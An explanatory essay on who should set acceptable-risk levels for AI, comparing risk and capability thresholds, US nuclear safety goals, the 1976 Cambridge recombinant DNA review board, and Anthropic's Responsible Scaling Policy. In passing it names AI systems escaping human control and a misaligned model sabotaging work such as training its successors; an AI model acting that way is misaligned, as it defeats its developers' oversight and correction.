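# Who decides how safe AI must be: developers, governments and the public in democratic societies

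## Why a safety standard is a political decision

An AI safety standard is a rule or target that an AI system or its developer must meet to count as safe enough. Some standards are laws. Others are policies that companies write for themselves, technical documents from standards bodies, or terms in government contracts. Much of the current argument concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models at least as capable as the best in existence. Regulators and developers worry about harms such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, terrorists obtaining biological weapons with a model's help, and AI systems escaping human control.

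No standard short of a ban removes these risks entirely, so whoever writes one has to decide what level of risk is acceptable, given the benefits and the alternatives. People in a democracy dispute who has the right to decide this. AI developers have done it in their own policies, legislatures and governments have claimed all or part of the decision, and a few experiments have put the question to ordinary citizens.

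### Estimating a risk and accepting it

Engineers and regulators use "risk" to mean the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. Estimating a risk means putting values on both, and new evidence can show that the estimate was wrong. People accept a risk when they judge it low enough, and that judgement depends on who benefits, who might get hurt and what the alternatives are.

Suppose a company has built a model that speeds up the search for new medicines. Two advisers, Ruth and Omar, agree on every number. The medicines would save about five lives a year. Releasing the model would also add a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that someone uses it to make a poison that kills 1,000 people, an average of one death every ten years. Ruth would release the model because it would save far more people than it would kill on average. Omar would not. He thinks a disaster that kills 1,000 people at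 once is worse than 1,000 separate deaths, and he objects that the victims may live in a country where the medicines are never available. More testing could not settle their disagreement, because neither doubts the figures.

Regulators disagree about how unlikely a large accident must be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a survey of official limits on accidents that kill 1,000 people. The loosest limit allowed a probability of one in a million a year, and the strictest allowed one in 100 billion. Part of that gap may come from the activities themselves, since some limits cover the transport of dangerous substances and others cover fixed installations and tunnels. But regulators also differ in how much they dislike large accidents. The Dutch nuclear authority sets its limit for an accident that kills 10 × N people at 10⁻⁵/N² a year, which is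 one in 100,000 for 10 deaths and one in a billion for 1,000 deaths. A hundredfold increase in deaths therefore cuts the permitted probability ten-thousandfold. A regulator who cared only about the average number of deaths would cut it a hundredfold, so the Dutch rule treats one large accident as worse than many small ones that kill the same number of people in total.

Estimating a risk and deciding whether to accept it are not fully separate, because someone has to choose what to estimate. Koessler and colleagues discuss several of these choices for AI. A limit on harm within 12 months would fit a company's business year, but it would miss an attack by a group that needs several years to develop a weapon. A limit on direct harms would count the victims of criminals who misuse a model, but not workers who lose their jobs to one. Two honest analysts who chose differently could report very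 different risks for the same model, and both could be right about what they measured.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A risk threshold is a stated limit on the likelihood or size of harm, above which an activity may not go ahead. In US aviation, for instance, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Many industries use two limits. Risk above the upper limit is unacceptable, whatever it would cost to reduce. Between the two, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which usually means adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. This requirement comes from a 1974 British workplace law, and critics have said it is vague and slows innovation.

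AI developers have mostly used capability thresholds, which are stated abilities that trigger required safeguards once a model reaches them. A threshold might be the ability to give usable instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. Developers test for such abilities before release and publish the thresholds in safety frameworks, their policies on which dangers they test for and how they respond to them. Laws often add a cruder measure, the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Koessler and colleagues think computation should serve only as a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look, because it is a poor guide to danger.

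Capability thresholds are attractive because developers can test for them, but a capability is only a proxy for risk. How much harm it leads to also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how skilled they are, whether they can get access, and how well society has prepared. A developer who asks only whether a capability could lead to disaster, not how likely that is, may set the threshold too strictly. Developers can also tolerate far more danger from one kind of capability than from another without noticing.

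Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, therefore propose working backwards from the risk. A company or regulator first sets a limit on risk, such as the number of percentage points by which a model may raise the yearly probability of a cyberattack above a given size. Analysts then map the routes by which a model could contribute to such an attack, and use the map to estimate the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit and which safeguards would bring it back under. That level becomes the capability threshold. Developers still test for capabilities, but now there is a stated reason for putting the threshold where it is.

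Setting limits on risk has several advantages. If the limits for biological attacks and cyberattacks both refer to expected deaths or economic damage, a developer can hold the two to the same standard. Fixing a limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide that whatever risk it has found is acceptable when its model is finished and a competitor is about to release one. And a regulator that sets a limit on risk does not have to prescribe particular safeguards, which may soon be out of date.

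The main objection to risk thresholds is that nobody can yet estimate these risks well. Past incidents are few, the most worrying events are rare and extreme, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about terrorists and weak points in national infrastructure. A strict limit also rewards companies for producing low estimates, which is easy when the science is this uncertain. Koessler and colleagues accept both points, so they want risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds but not determine them, at least until the estimates improve. They answer the complaint that society will never agree on a number by arguing that companies already choose one implicitly each time they release a model.

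According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers still express acceptable risk mostly through capability thresholds. Many also rely on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to some baseline, but they do not agree on the baseline. A developer may find that its model adds a large risk compared with a world without AI, but almost none compared with a world in which rivals have already released similar models. If every developer uses the second baseline, each can add to the danger while reporting that it has added almost nothing.

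Numerical thresholds can make safety decisions look more scientific than they are. At a meeting during the AI Action Summit, experts, including participants from AI developers and the nuclear and aviation industries, acknowledged that thresholds are full of value judgements and that expressing a threshold as a probability can hide them. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of the discussion, also records a call to include the public in setting thresholds. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to set the limits, and better incentives, because the harms would fall largely on people outside the company. A regulator would still have to decide what the limits should be.

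### Three early answers to "how safe is safe enough?"

People asked how safe nuclear power, pesticides and cars must be long before they asked the same about AI. In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr proposed inferring the answer from existing behaviour. He assumed that society had, by trial and error, reached a roughly optimal balance between the risks and benefits of familiar activities, so statistics on those activities would reveal how much risk people accept for a given benefit. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein summarise his findings in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*. Acceptable risk rose roughly with the cube of the benefit, so an activity with twice the benefit could carry about eight times the risk. The public would also accept risks about 1,000 times greater from activities people choose, such as skiing, than from hazards imposed on them, such as food preservatives.

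This method, known as revealed preferences, is weak because past behaviour shows what people would accept only if they knew the risks, had real alternatives and agreed to the trade-off. Many did not. A factory worker who breathed asbestos dust in 1950 was not showing a willingness to accept its risks. For a new technology, there is also no past behaviour to study.

In 1978, psychologists led by Baruch Fischhoff asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, and their husbands, about 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power. Each participant rated either the risks or the benefits of every item. They then judged whether each item's present risk was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer it would have to be. Finally, they scored each item on nine characteristics, including whether people take the risk voluntarily and whether it could kill many people at once.

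Surveys of these expressed preferences have tended to find that people consider the present risk of most activities too high, which counts against Starr's claim that society had already found the right balance. They do support his view that people tolerate more risk in return for large benefits. But voluntariness was only one of several influences, along with control, familiarity, fairness and the potential for catastrophe. Slovic and colleagues also found that experts' judgments of a technology's "risk" closely match its expected annual deaths. Laypeople can estimate those deaths reasonably well when asked, but their judgments of risk also include other concerns, such as threats to future generations. Some disputes between experts and the public are therefore about which facts matter, even when they look like public ignorance of the facts.

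Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with a more varied group of US residents recruited online in 2013. The ranking of risks had hardly changed in almost 40 years, though dread now had more influence on it. People's estimates of a risk could also differ greatly from their willingness to accept it. The participants who rated risks scored handguns highest of all 30 items, yet on average wanted them only 1.1 times safer. They scored police work well below handguns but wanted it about 12 times safer.

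The handgun figure is a geometric mean, so a person who wants handguns ten times safer cancels out a person who would allow ten times the risk. An average that suggests people are content may therefore hide bitter disagreement. The method's main weakness as a way to set policy is that a survey collects opinions but provides no rule for deciding between them, and respondents do not have to pay for the safety they ask for. Critics in the early 1980s went further. Mary Douglas and Aaron Wildavsky objected that such studies ignore the social processes that lead a society to fear some risks and overlook others. Harry Otway and Kerry Thomas thought the talk of risk perception concealed the real dispute over the legitimacy of institutions and the fair distribution of hazards and benefits. Slovic and colleagues replied that knowing how people think about risk can inform policy even if it cannot resolve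 everything.

Analysts using formal cost-benefit analysis convert expected harms, benefits and the cost of precautions into a common unit, usually money, and recommend the option with the largest net benefit. The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette, in *A Defense of Risk Cost Benefit Analysis*, calls it very likely the most used economic method in the United States for evaluating technological projects, from a liquefied gas plant to a yellow dye in margarine. She defends the method and blames its bad reputation on people who apply it in biased ways. Her defense has some merit, because an explicit calculation lets opponents see which assumptions produced the result.

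Its main weakness is that the analyst must choose how to convert everything into the common unit, which means putting a value on a human life, on future generations and on caution under uncertainty. In its simplest form, the method also adds up gains and losses without regard to who receives them, so it would support Ruth's position. Koessler and colleagues identify maritime regulators as among the few to have used the approach systematically. Those regulators looked at aviation to work out how much benefit should justify one expected death, and they used company revenue as the measure of benefit. For AI, that measure would leave out a good deal, because the value of a scientific discovery may never appear in the revenue of the company whose model helped to make it.

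Most regulators seem to have taken the easier course of copying limits from other industries or countries. This is why several fields use the same limit, a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death for an individual. But a copied limit rests on someone else's judgement about the benefits in that other industry or country.

### What makes such a decision legitimate

None of these methods can prove to Omar that he should accept the risk, but he might still accept the decision. A legitimate decision is one that the people bound by it have reason to accept even when they disagree with it. Political scientists have tried to explain where this legitimacy comes from.

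A widely used account of political legitimacy grew out of arguments about the European Union. In 1999 the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two sources of legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from participation, when citizens vote, make demands and have representatives who take part in the decision. Output legitimacy comes from laws and rules that solve the problems they address. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added throughput legitimacy, which depends on how demands are turned into results. A process has it when the people in charge have to answer for their decisions, citizens can get information about those decisions, organised groups outside government get a hearing, and the work is done efficiently. Schmidt matches input to Abraham Lincoln's government by and of the people and output to his government for the people, and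 adds government *with* the people to describe throughput.

In the invented case, input legitimacy would come from elected representatives voting on how much risk to allow. Throughput legitimacy would come from published reasons and a hearing where Omar could challenge them. Output legitimacy would come if the medicines worked and nobody was poisoned.

One kind of legitimacy does not automatically make up for a lack of another. A parliament can vote for a useless rule, and a small group of experts can write an excellent one in private. Schmidt holds that the three kinds of legitimacy affect each other for better or worse, so a gain in one need not mean a loss in another. She later argued, in *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?* (2019), that a good process is necessary but cannot replace participation or results.

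A standard's results are especially weak grounds for accepting it when the danger is a rare catastrophe. If a standard allows a disaster with a probability of 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of getting through 20 years without one is about 99.8 per cent. A standard 100 times stricter would almost certainly leave the same clean record. For a long time, then, the people endangered by a bad standard could not tell from experience that it was bad, and they would have to judge it by who made it and how.

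### Six questions to ask of any standard

Readers can use six questions to compare a company policy with a statute, or a ministry's secret rule with the advice of a citizens' panel.

1. **Who set the acceptable level of risk?** This may not be whoever wrote the rule. A law can require a company to publish a threshold and leave the company to choose where it lies.
2. **On what authority?** A legislature can point to an election and an agency to a statute. A developer can point to its ownership of the model or its technical knowledge.
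3. **Was the standard public?** Outsiders cannot contest a limit that they cannot read.
4. **Who could take part?** A public comment period, a meeting for invited companies and a binding vote give people very different amounts of influence.
5. **Who could overturn it?** A court, a legislature or the voters may have that power, or only the body that wrote the standard.
6. **What followed a breach?** A fine or a halt to a release gives a standard force. If the developer can respond to a breach by rewriting the threshold, the acceptable level of risk is whatever the developer last decided.

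## Earlier decisions: nuclear safety goals and genetic research in Cambridge

In two American cases from the 1970s and 1980s, very different groups judged how much risk was acceptable. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, set numerical safety goals for nuclear power. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the city council asked a group of residents whether to let Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) do a new kind of genetic research.

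### How the nuclear regulator chose its numbers

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 calls for "adequate protection" of public health and safety, but Congress did not define the phrase and left regulators to decide how safe a reactor had to be. For the next two decades, regulators made pessimistic assumptions about possible accidents and required several layers of protection against them. They could not calculate how much risk remained until a federal study provided a method in 1975.

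After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979, a presidential commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's own inquiry both urged the agency to explain more clearly how safe it thought reactors should be, according to its 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. The agency's expert panel, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, drafted trial goals in 1980. It treated choosing limits as a mainly social and political task, separate from the technical work of estimating risks.

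The advisers based their limits on the risks of other ways to make electricity. They estimated that pollution from a coal plant killed between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours it generated. They therefore proposed that a nuclear plant producing the same amount should cause no more than 10 delayed cancer deaths, and preferably fewer than two. They also wanted to count one accident that killed many people quickly as slightly worse than several small accidents that killed the same number in total.

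The Atomic Industrial Forum, a nuclear industry trade association, suggested that a plant should add no more than 1 in 100,000 to the yearly risk of death of the most exposed person nearby. Chauncey Starr, who had earlier tried to infer acceptable risk from people's existing behaviour, now worked for the power companies' research institute. He proposed an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 a year, about the risk people accept in everyday life, and a design target of 1 in 100 million. He also argued that a company's wish to protect its investment would often make it more careful than public safety required.

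The NRC held two workshops in 1981, attended by people from industry, universities and public interest groups. It published draft goals for public comment in February 1982 and a revised version in 1983, which it tried out for two years. During those two years, staff could not use the goals to decide on licences and nobody could litigate them in the agency's hearings. The commissioners issued the final policy in August 1986.

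The first general nuclear safety goal is that people should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health" from nuclear plants. The second is that the risk to society should be no greater than that of competing ways to generate electricity, and should not add significantly to other risks. The commissioners then set the threshold for "significant" at 0.1 per cent of the risks people already face.

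For sudden deaths after an accident, the calculation starts from the chance that an American will die in an accident of any kind, which was about 5 in 10,000 a year. One thousandth of that is the most a plant should add for an average person living within a mile:

5/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 5/10,000,000, or 5 in 10 million a year.

For cancer, the background risk of death was about 2 in 1,000 a year, and the limit covers people within ten miles:

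2/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 2/1,000,000, or 2 in a million a year.

Someone living within a mile of a plant that only just met both limits would face an added risk of about 2.5 in a million a year. That is a quarter of what the trade association proposed and a fortieth of Starr's upper bound. The comparison with the association's figure is rough, because that figure applied to the most exposed person and the NRC's to an average neighbour. Still, the NRC clearly did not just adopt the industry's numbers.

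The commissioners thought 0.1 per cent was low enough that people living near a plant would have no special reason to worry. They added that a larger risk would not necessarily be significant. No calculation could have shown that 0.1 per cent was a better choice than 0.01 or 1 per cent.

### What the nuclear goals left out

Some of the value judgements were in the technical details. The 1983 version averaged cancer risk over everyone within 50 miles of a plant. Most of them would live too far away to face much danger, so including them would have lowered the average. Switching to ten miles made the limit stricter without changing the 0.1 per cent figure.

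The cancer limit also protects individuals without capping the total number of deaths, as the advisory committee acknowledged. If 10,000 people live within ten miles of a plant, the limit allows an average of one extra cancer death every 50 years. If a million people live there, it allows two every year. The NRC tried to deal with this separately by favouring sites in less populated areas.

Both numerical limits cover only deaths. An accident that forced thousands of people to abandon their homes but killed nobody would breach neither. NRC staff raised the problem of contaminated land in 1997, pointing to the Chernobyl disaster, but later advised against a numerical goal for it because the consequences were too hard to predict. After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, most of the advisory committee wanted to explore changing the rules to take more account of economic damage. Three members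 preferred to update the agency's guidance on cost-benefit analysis, and the commissioners chose that narrower option in 2013.

The policy addresses severe accidents that kill nobody, but sets no numerical limit on them. The commissioners said they would aim for reasonable assurance that no US plant would suffer severe core damage, partly because such accidents erode public confidence. Earlier drafts had included a numerical target for core melts, which the commissioners dropped. They brought back a similar one in 1990 as a benchmark for judging regulations. Under this benchmark, a reactor should have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage each year. If 100 reactors were exactly at that limit, there would be one such accident a century on average.

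A damaged core harms the public mainly if radioactive material escapes, so the agency also needed a target for releases. The 1986 policy suggested that the chance of a "large release" should be below one in a million per reactor each year. Staff struggled to define "large". In 1993 they concluded that any workable definition would make this target several orders of magnitude stricter than the health limits it was supposed to support, and the commissioners let them stop trying. Staff later adopted a different measure, the chance of a large release before people nearby could evacuate, with a guideline of 1 in 100,000 a year. A reactor that meets the core-damage target of 1 in 10,000 a year also meets this guideline if its containment building fails in no more than one core-damage accident in ten.

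A plant does not have to meet any of these numbers to get a licence. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, a comparison of high-risk industries by Behrens and Özcan, describes the core-damage figure as something operators must demonstrate, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission explicitly declined to make it a requirement. In 1990 the commissioners said risk estimates were too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. A resident who believed a local plant exceeded the goals could raise this as one factor in a licensing case, but the goals alone could not decide the case.

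The goals still affect regulation, sometimes in the industry's favour. Travers (2001) noted in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, a staff paper to the commissioners, that the policy had shaped the analysis of proposed changes to existing plants, although it was not a regulation. When a plant already provides adequate protection, the NRC can order further improvements only if they would substantially increase safety and justify their cost. Staff use the safety goals to judge whether an increase is substantial. The goals can therefore limit how much extra safety the regulator demands, as well as how much risk it tolerates.

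The advisory committee supported numerical goals because they would help staff and companies make more consistent decisions. But it was also one of their sharper critics, warning that cost-benefit analysis might come to dominate safety decisions and that nobody could calculate precise values for these risks. The calculations mostly reflected a plant's design, for instance, and took little account of how well people ran it. Travers's staff proposed an amended policy in 2001, but the commissioners rejected it, and the 1986 text still stands.

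### Cambridge asks its residents

In recombinant DNA research, scientists join DNA from different organisms and put it into a living cell, often a bacterium, which copies it. In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked their colleagues to postpone some of these experiments because they might create dangerous organisms. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to discuss how to resume the research. They agreed that most of it could go ahead with precautions matched to the estimated danger, and that a few experiments were too risky to attempt.

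In Asilomar's defense, the scientists paused their own research before anyone had shown that it caused harm, but many of those deciding what risk was acceptable wanted to do the experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, turned the idea of matching precautions to danger into national guidelines. The guidelines sorted laboratories into four levels of physical containment, from P1 for the least dangerous work to P4 for the most.

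On 23 June 1976, the day the NIH released its guidelines, residents filled Cambridge City Hall for a hearing on Harvard's plan to build a P3 laboratory. Mayor Alfred Vellucci asked the scientists whether they ever had accidents or showed poor judgement. He wanted a two-year moratorium, according to *From Controversy to Cure*, a journalist's later account. In July the council instead voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported at the time. The council later extended it by three months, according to *Testing 'God's Law'*, a 2023 retrospective in The Harvard Crimson.

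The council also created the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. In a letter from the City of Cambridge (1976), the city manager, James Sullivan, explained how he had chosen its members. Some people had wanted a mix of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, but he thought the two camps would fight over the neutral members. Others had wanted scientists, but he rejected that too, because scientists were themselves divided and few people who understood the subject would come without a firm opinion. He also saw a problem in letting people with a stake in the experiments control them.

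Sullivan appointed nine residents to the board. They included the city's health commissioner, a doctor specialising in infectious diseases, a public health nurse, a structural engineer, a former mayor who ran a business, a former city councillor, the secretary to a hospital's board and a member of a neighbourhood committee. None was a research scientist. The group was not a random sample of Cambridge residents, since at least three worked in medicine or public health and two had held elected office. The board's authority came from the council and from Sullivan.

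Sullivan asked the board to consider whether P3 research could harm public health in the city, rather than whether genetic engineering was a good idea. He also asked it to review the NIH's containment methods, the monitoring of laboratories and the plans for accidents such as fires. The board could hire scientific consultants, see laboratory designs, request reports from the universities' own safety committees and take questions from residents. It spent roughly 100 hours over about four months hearing testimony and deliberating.

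Supporters of the research hoped it would lead to cheaper insulin, a better understanding of cancer and crops that could fix their own nitrogen. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA There Is Time to Think* (1976), an opinion article published while the board was sitting, listed these benefits but argued that the possible biological hazards were a good reason to continue the moratorium. Some opponents worried more broadly that the work was a first step towards genetic engineering of people, but the board's health-related brief gave it little scope to address this.

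In December 1976, the board recommended that P3 research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with additional safeguards. Institutions would have to write procedure manuals, train their staff and put someone from the community on their safety committees. They would also have to test organisms for resistance to common antibiotics and try to detect whether any organisms had escaped into laboratory workers. The board wrote that scientific knowledge and its benefits could not justify exposing the public to risk unless informed citizens were willing to accept it.

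George Wald, a Nobel Prize-winning biologist at Harvard, still opposed the research. Vellucci asked for another 90 days of moratorium and got 30, according to *DNA, Eventually*, Dalton's report from the council meeting. But in February 1977 the council unanimously passed an ordinance based on the board's recommendations. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* noted that even Vellucci had voted for it.

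The Cambridge City Council's ordinance (1977) made the NIH guidelines local law and added the board's safeguards. Local law mattered because the NIH could enforce its guidelines mainly by threatening to withdraw funding, so it had little power over laboratories that did not depend on its grants. The city also set up a new citizens' committee to oversee the research. In 1980, when companies were becoming interested in making products with recombinant DNA, the council revived the original board to study manufacturing (McKibben, 1980, *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*).

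The board's main achievement may have been to make the decision acceptable to people who had disagreed about it. The council went from a 5–4 split to a unanimous vote in seven months, and its most prominent sceptic voted for rules that let the research continue. One city's experience is limited evidence, especially since Cambridge had unusually easy access to experts on both sides and the council could have ignored the board's advice. Because a catastrophe would be rare, the absence of one since then is weak evidence that the board judged the risk correctly.

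### Did democratic deliberation set America's safety limits?

Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI development has broken with a democratic tradition of deciding how much risk to accept. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry. They say most US thresholds for safety-critical systems came from broad deliberation among elected representatives, regulators and experts. In their view, AI companies and "AI safety" organisations are now setting risk tolerances themselves, using fears of an arms race with China and of human extinction to justify the military's rapid adoption of AI. They also accuse the field of loosening the meaning of established engineering terms such as "safety case", a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

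Khlaaf and West rely heavily on Starr, who thought that experts in a democracy should estimate risks and leave decisions about them to others. Starr distinguished two ways of valuing harm. One adds up harm across society, so 365 people disabled for a day count the same as one person disabled for a year. The other treats the single person's year as worse. He believed that autocracies and military organisations leaned towards the first, while democracies used a mixture. Khlaaf and West see the arms-race argument as a shift towards the autocratic approach, because individuals would bear more risk for national advantage.

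The NRC's record supports part of this history. The president nominated the commissioners, the Senate confirmed them, and they acted under a law passed by Congress. They published drafts, invited criticism and changed the policy after a trial period. Reactor owners could propose limits but not set their own. In these respects, the process was more open and more independent of industry than a company's decision about its own AI model.

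But "broad democratic deliberation" overstates the public's role. Elected representatives left "adequate protection" undefined, and a handful of commissioners eventually chose the 0.1 per cent figure. Public interest groups took part in the workshops, but nobody asked the people who lived near reactors to vote on the number or gave a panel of them time to study it. The history is also hard to reconcile with the claim that Cold War nuclear researchers established society's accepted thresholds. Nobody could calculate the overall risk from US reactors until 1975, and the NRC did not adopt its goals until 1986.

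Khlaaf and West's example of such a threshold weakens their case. They cite Starr's upper bound of 1 in 10,000 deaths a year and his target of 1 in 100 million. The power industry's research institute proposed those numbers, and the NRC adopted neither. The NRC set its own limits through a more public process, and they were far stricter than Starr's upper bound.

Cambridge comes closer to the deliberation they describe, because residents studied the evidence and elected councillors voted on their advice. But the residents started from federal guidelines that grew out of a scientists' meeting, and did not set a number for acceptable risk.

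In other industries, public agencies generally make the decision. Behrens and Özcan compared nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, and found that governments commonly define acceptable risk and companies have to show that their products meet the standard. The US Food and Drug Administration uses numerical limits for some chemicals in food, while Britain's nuclear regulator relies mainly on the "as low as reasonably practicable" test and judges each plant individually. In AI, by contrast, Behrens and Özcan found that developers mostly governed themselves under voluntary commitments. The precedents therefore support Khlaaf and West's objection to companies setting their own limits better than they support the idea that the public set the limits in the past.

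### Could the public choose a failure rate for AI?

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a way to separate the political decision from the technical one. After public deliberation, a public authority would set an acceptable failure rate for an AI system and define the conditions in which that limit applies. Engineers would then test whether the system met it. For an automatic braking system, the authority might decide how often the software may fail to recognise a pedestrian, and specify that the limit covers glare, scratched lenses and electronic noise. Testers would show the system many images altered in these ways and calculate an upper bound on its failure rate. The system would pass only if this bound was no higher than the rate the authority had set.

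This division of labour resembles the one the NRC's advisers made in 1980. Because the limit is fixed in advance and published, people who object to the risk can argue about a specific number. Levy and Perl leave open how the public should deliberate. The Cambridge case suggests that a small group of residents can learn enough about a technical subject to recommend sensible conditions, but it provides no evidence that they could choose between a failure rate of one in a million and one in a billion. Levy and Perl borrow aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours for their own braking example.

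That choice also exposes a practical problem. The statistical formula they use to decide how many images to test becomes extremely demanding when the limit is strict. For a margin of error of one in a billion with 99 per cent confidence, testers would need about

ln(100) / (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images.

At a million images a second, this would take more than 70,000 years. A margin of one in a thousand would need only about 2.3 million images, but a braking system that missed one pedestrian in a thousand could kill many people. Other statistical methods need far fewer tests when a system almost never fails, but even those would require billions of error-free trials to support a limit of one in a billion, so the public could choose a rate that nobody could verify.

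Many of the most serious dangers from frontier models come from deliberate misuse, which is a harder problem. Levy and Perl's method measures failures caused by ordinary variation in a system's inputs and does not cover deliberate attacks. The NRC faced a similar difficulty in 1983, when it excluded sabotage from its safety goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk. It promised to keep that risk very low but did not define "very low".

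## Developers decide: the safety frameworks of Anthropic and OpenAI

American reactor owners could propose safety limits, but a federal regulator set them. AI developers have had much more freedom to set their own. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, voluntarily published the first version of its safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, did the same in December. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* lists laws in California, New York and the EU among those that have since built on these frameworks. Even where a law now requires a framework, the developer decides much of what goes into it.

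### How Anthropic decides that a model is safe enough

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) deals with catastrophic risks, by which the company means harms on the scale of threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current in early December. It covers four dangers:

- A model could give people with a basic technical education serious help in making a known type of chemical or biological weapon.
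- A model could replace the rare experts whom a well-funded group would need to develop a new weapon of that kind.
- A misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could sabotage important work, such as the training of its successors.
- Models could automate AI research or greatly accelerate it.

Anthropic sets no numerical limit on any of these risks. Instead, its specialists test the models, sometimes with outside help, and draft a Risk Report every three to six months. For each danger, they assess how much risk remains after safeguards. They must also explain whether the benefits justify the risk. Colleagues look for weaknesses in the draft, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate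 and whether development or release can go ahead.

The two officers send their decision and the report to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors. The board and the trust usually learn of a decision after the officers have made it. They have to approve a report only if Anthropic's case relies heavily on marginal risk, the risk its models add to that posed by rivals' models. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to demand an outside review of any report and reject Anthropic's choice of reviewer.

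Unless the trust asks for one, Anthropic must get a full outside review only when a report meets two conditions: it covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research, and its public version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions themselves. Anthropic and the trust decide whether a report meets these conditions. Reviewers have 30 days to comment and may publish their objections, but they normally start after the chief executive has decided, and they cannot block a release.

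The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the trust. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so the public may first learn of a weaker rule on the day it applies.

The policy gives employees some ways to object. At least 200 of them see the complete Risk Report, and any employee can report a suspected breach anonymously. About once a year, an outside organisation checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, though not whether it reached the right conclusions. But under the policy, nobody outside the company and its trust can overturn a decision to release a model.

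### From a promise to pause to conditional commitments

Anthropic's first policy contained a firmer promise. It defined capability levels and the protections each level required. According to GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep risks "below acceptable levels". Anthropic decided what was acceptable, but the promise did not depend on how other companies behaved.

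The company relaxed some of the details before it gave up that promise. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits to four lapses in the first year. It finished one round of tests three days late, which hardly matters. More seriously, some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, so they could have underestimated the models. In one area, the company had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold safety margin the policy called for.

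Anthropic judged that these lapses had created minimal risk. In an October 2024 revision of its framework, it extended the interval between tests from three months to six and replaced the sixfold margin with informal estimates, because it did not think the science could support a precise figure. That may well be true, but the company had missed a target and then removed it. Not every change weakened the framework, since Anthropic also brought in internal critics and outside experts to comment on its assessments.

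In May 2025, Anthropic decided that its next security standard did not have to protect models from theft by sophisticated insiders. The company reasoned that the main danger from biological weapons came from large numbers of people gaining access to an unguarded model, and that few employees could steal one. Eight days later, it put the standard into effect for the first time.

Anthropic dropped the promise itself in February 2026, with version 3.0. It said it faced a collective action problem. If one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

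Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For example, if a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new biological weapon, Anthropic recommends that the developer make a strong case that even well-funded groups could not misuse or steal it. Making that case would probably require security good enough to stop most hacking operations by leading states. For its own models, Anthropic promises to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to a wider range of uses, and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats. It says it cannot commit to following the stricter recommendation on its own.

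Its remaining promises to delay depend on its competitors. They apply only to models that have crossed the threshold for automating AI research:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

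If Anthropic instead has one close rival with poor safeguards, neither promise applies, although this may be when the public would most want somebody to stop. Anthropic has no obligation to pause in other circumstances, but it says it would "strongly consider" doing so, and in April 2026 it clarified that the policy leaves it free to.

The new policy does require Anthropic to admit when a model poses a large risk, even if it adds little to the risk from other companies' models. Anthropic must also publish a roadmap of safety goals, although it describes these as "not hard commitments".

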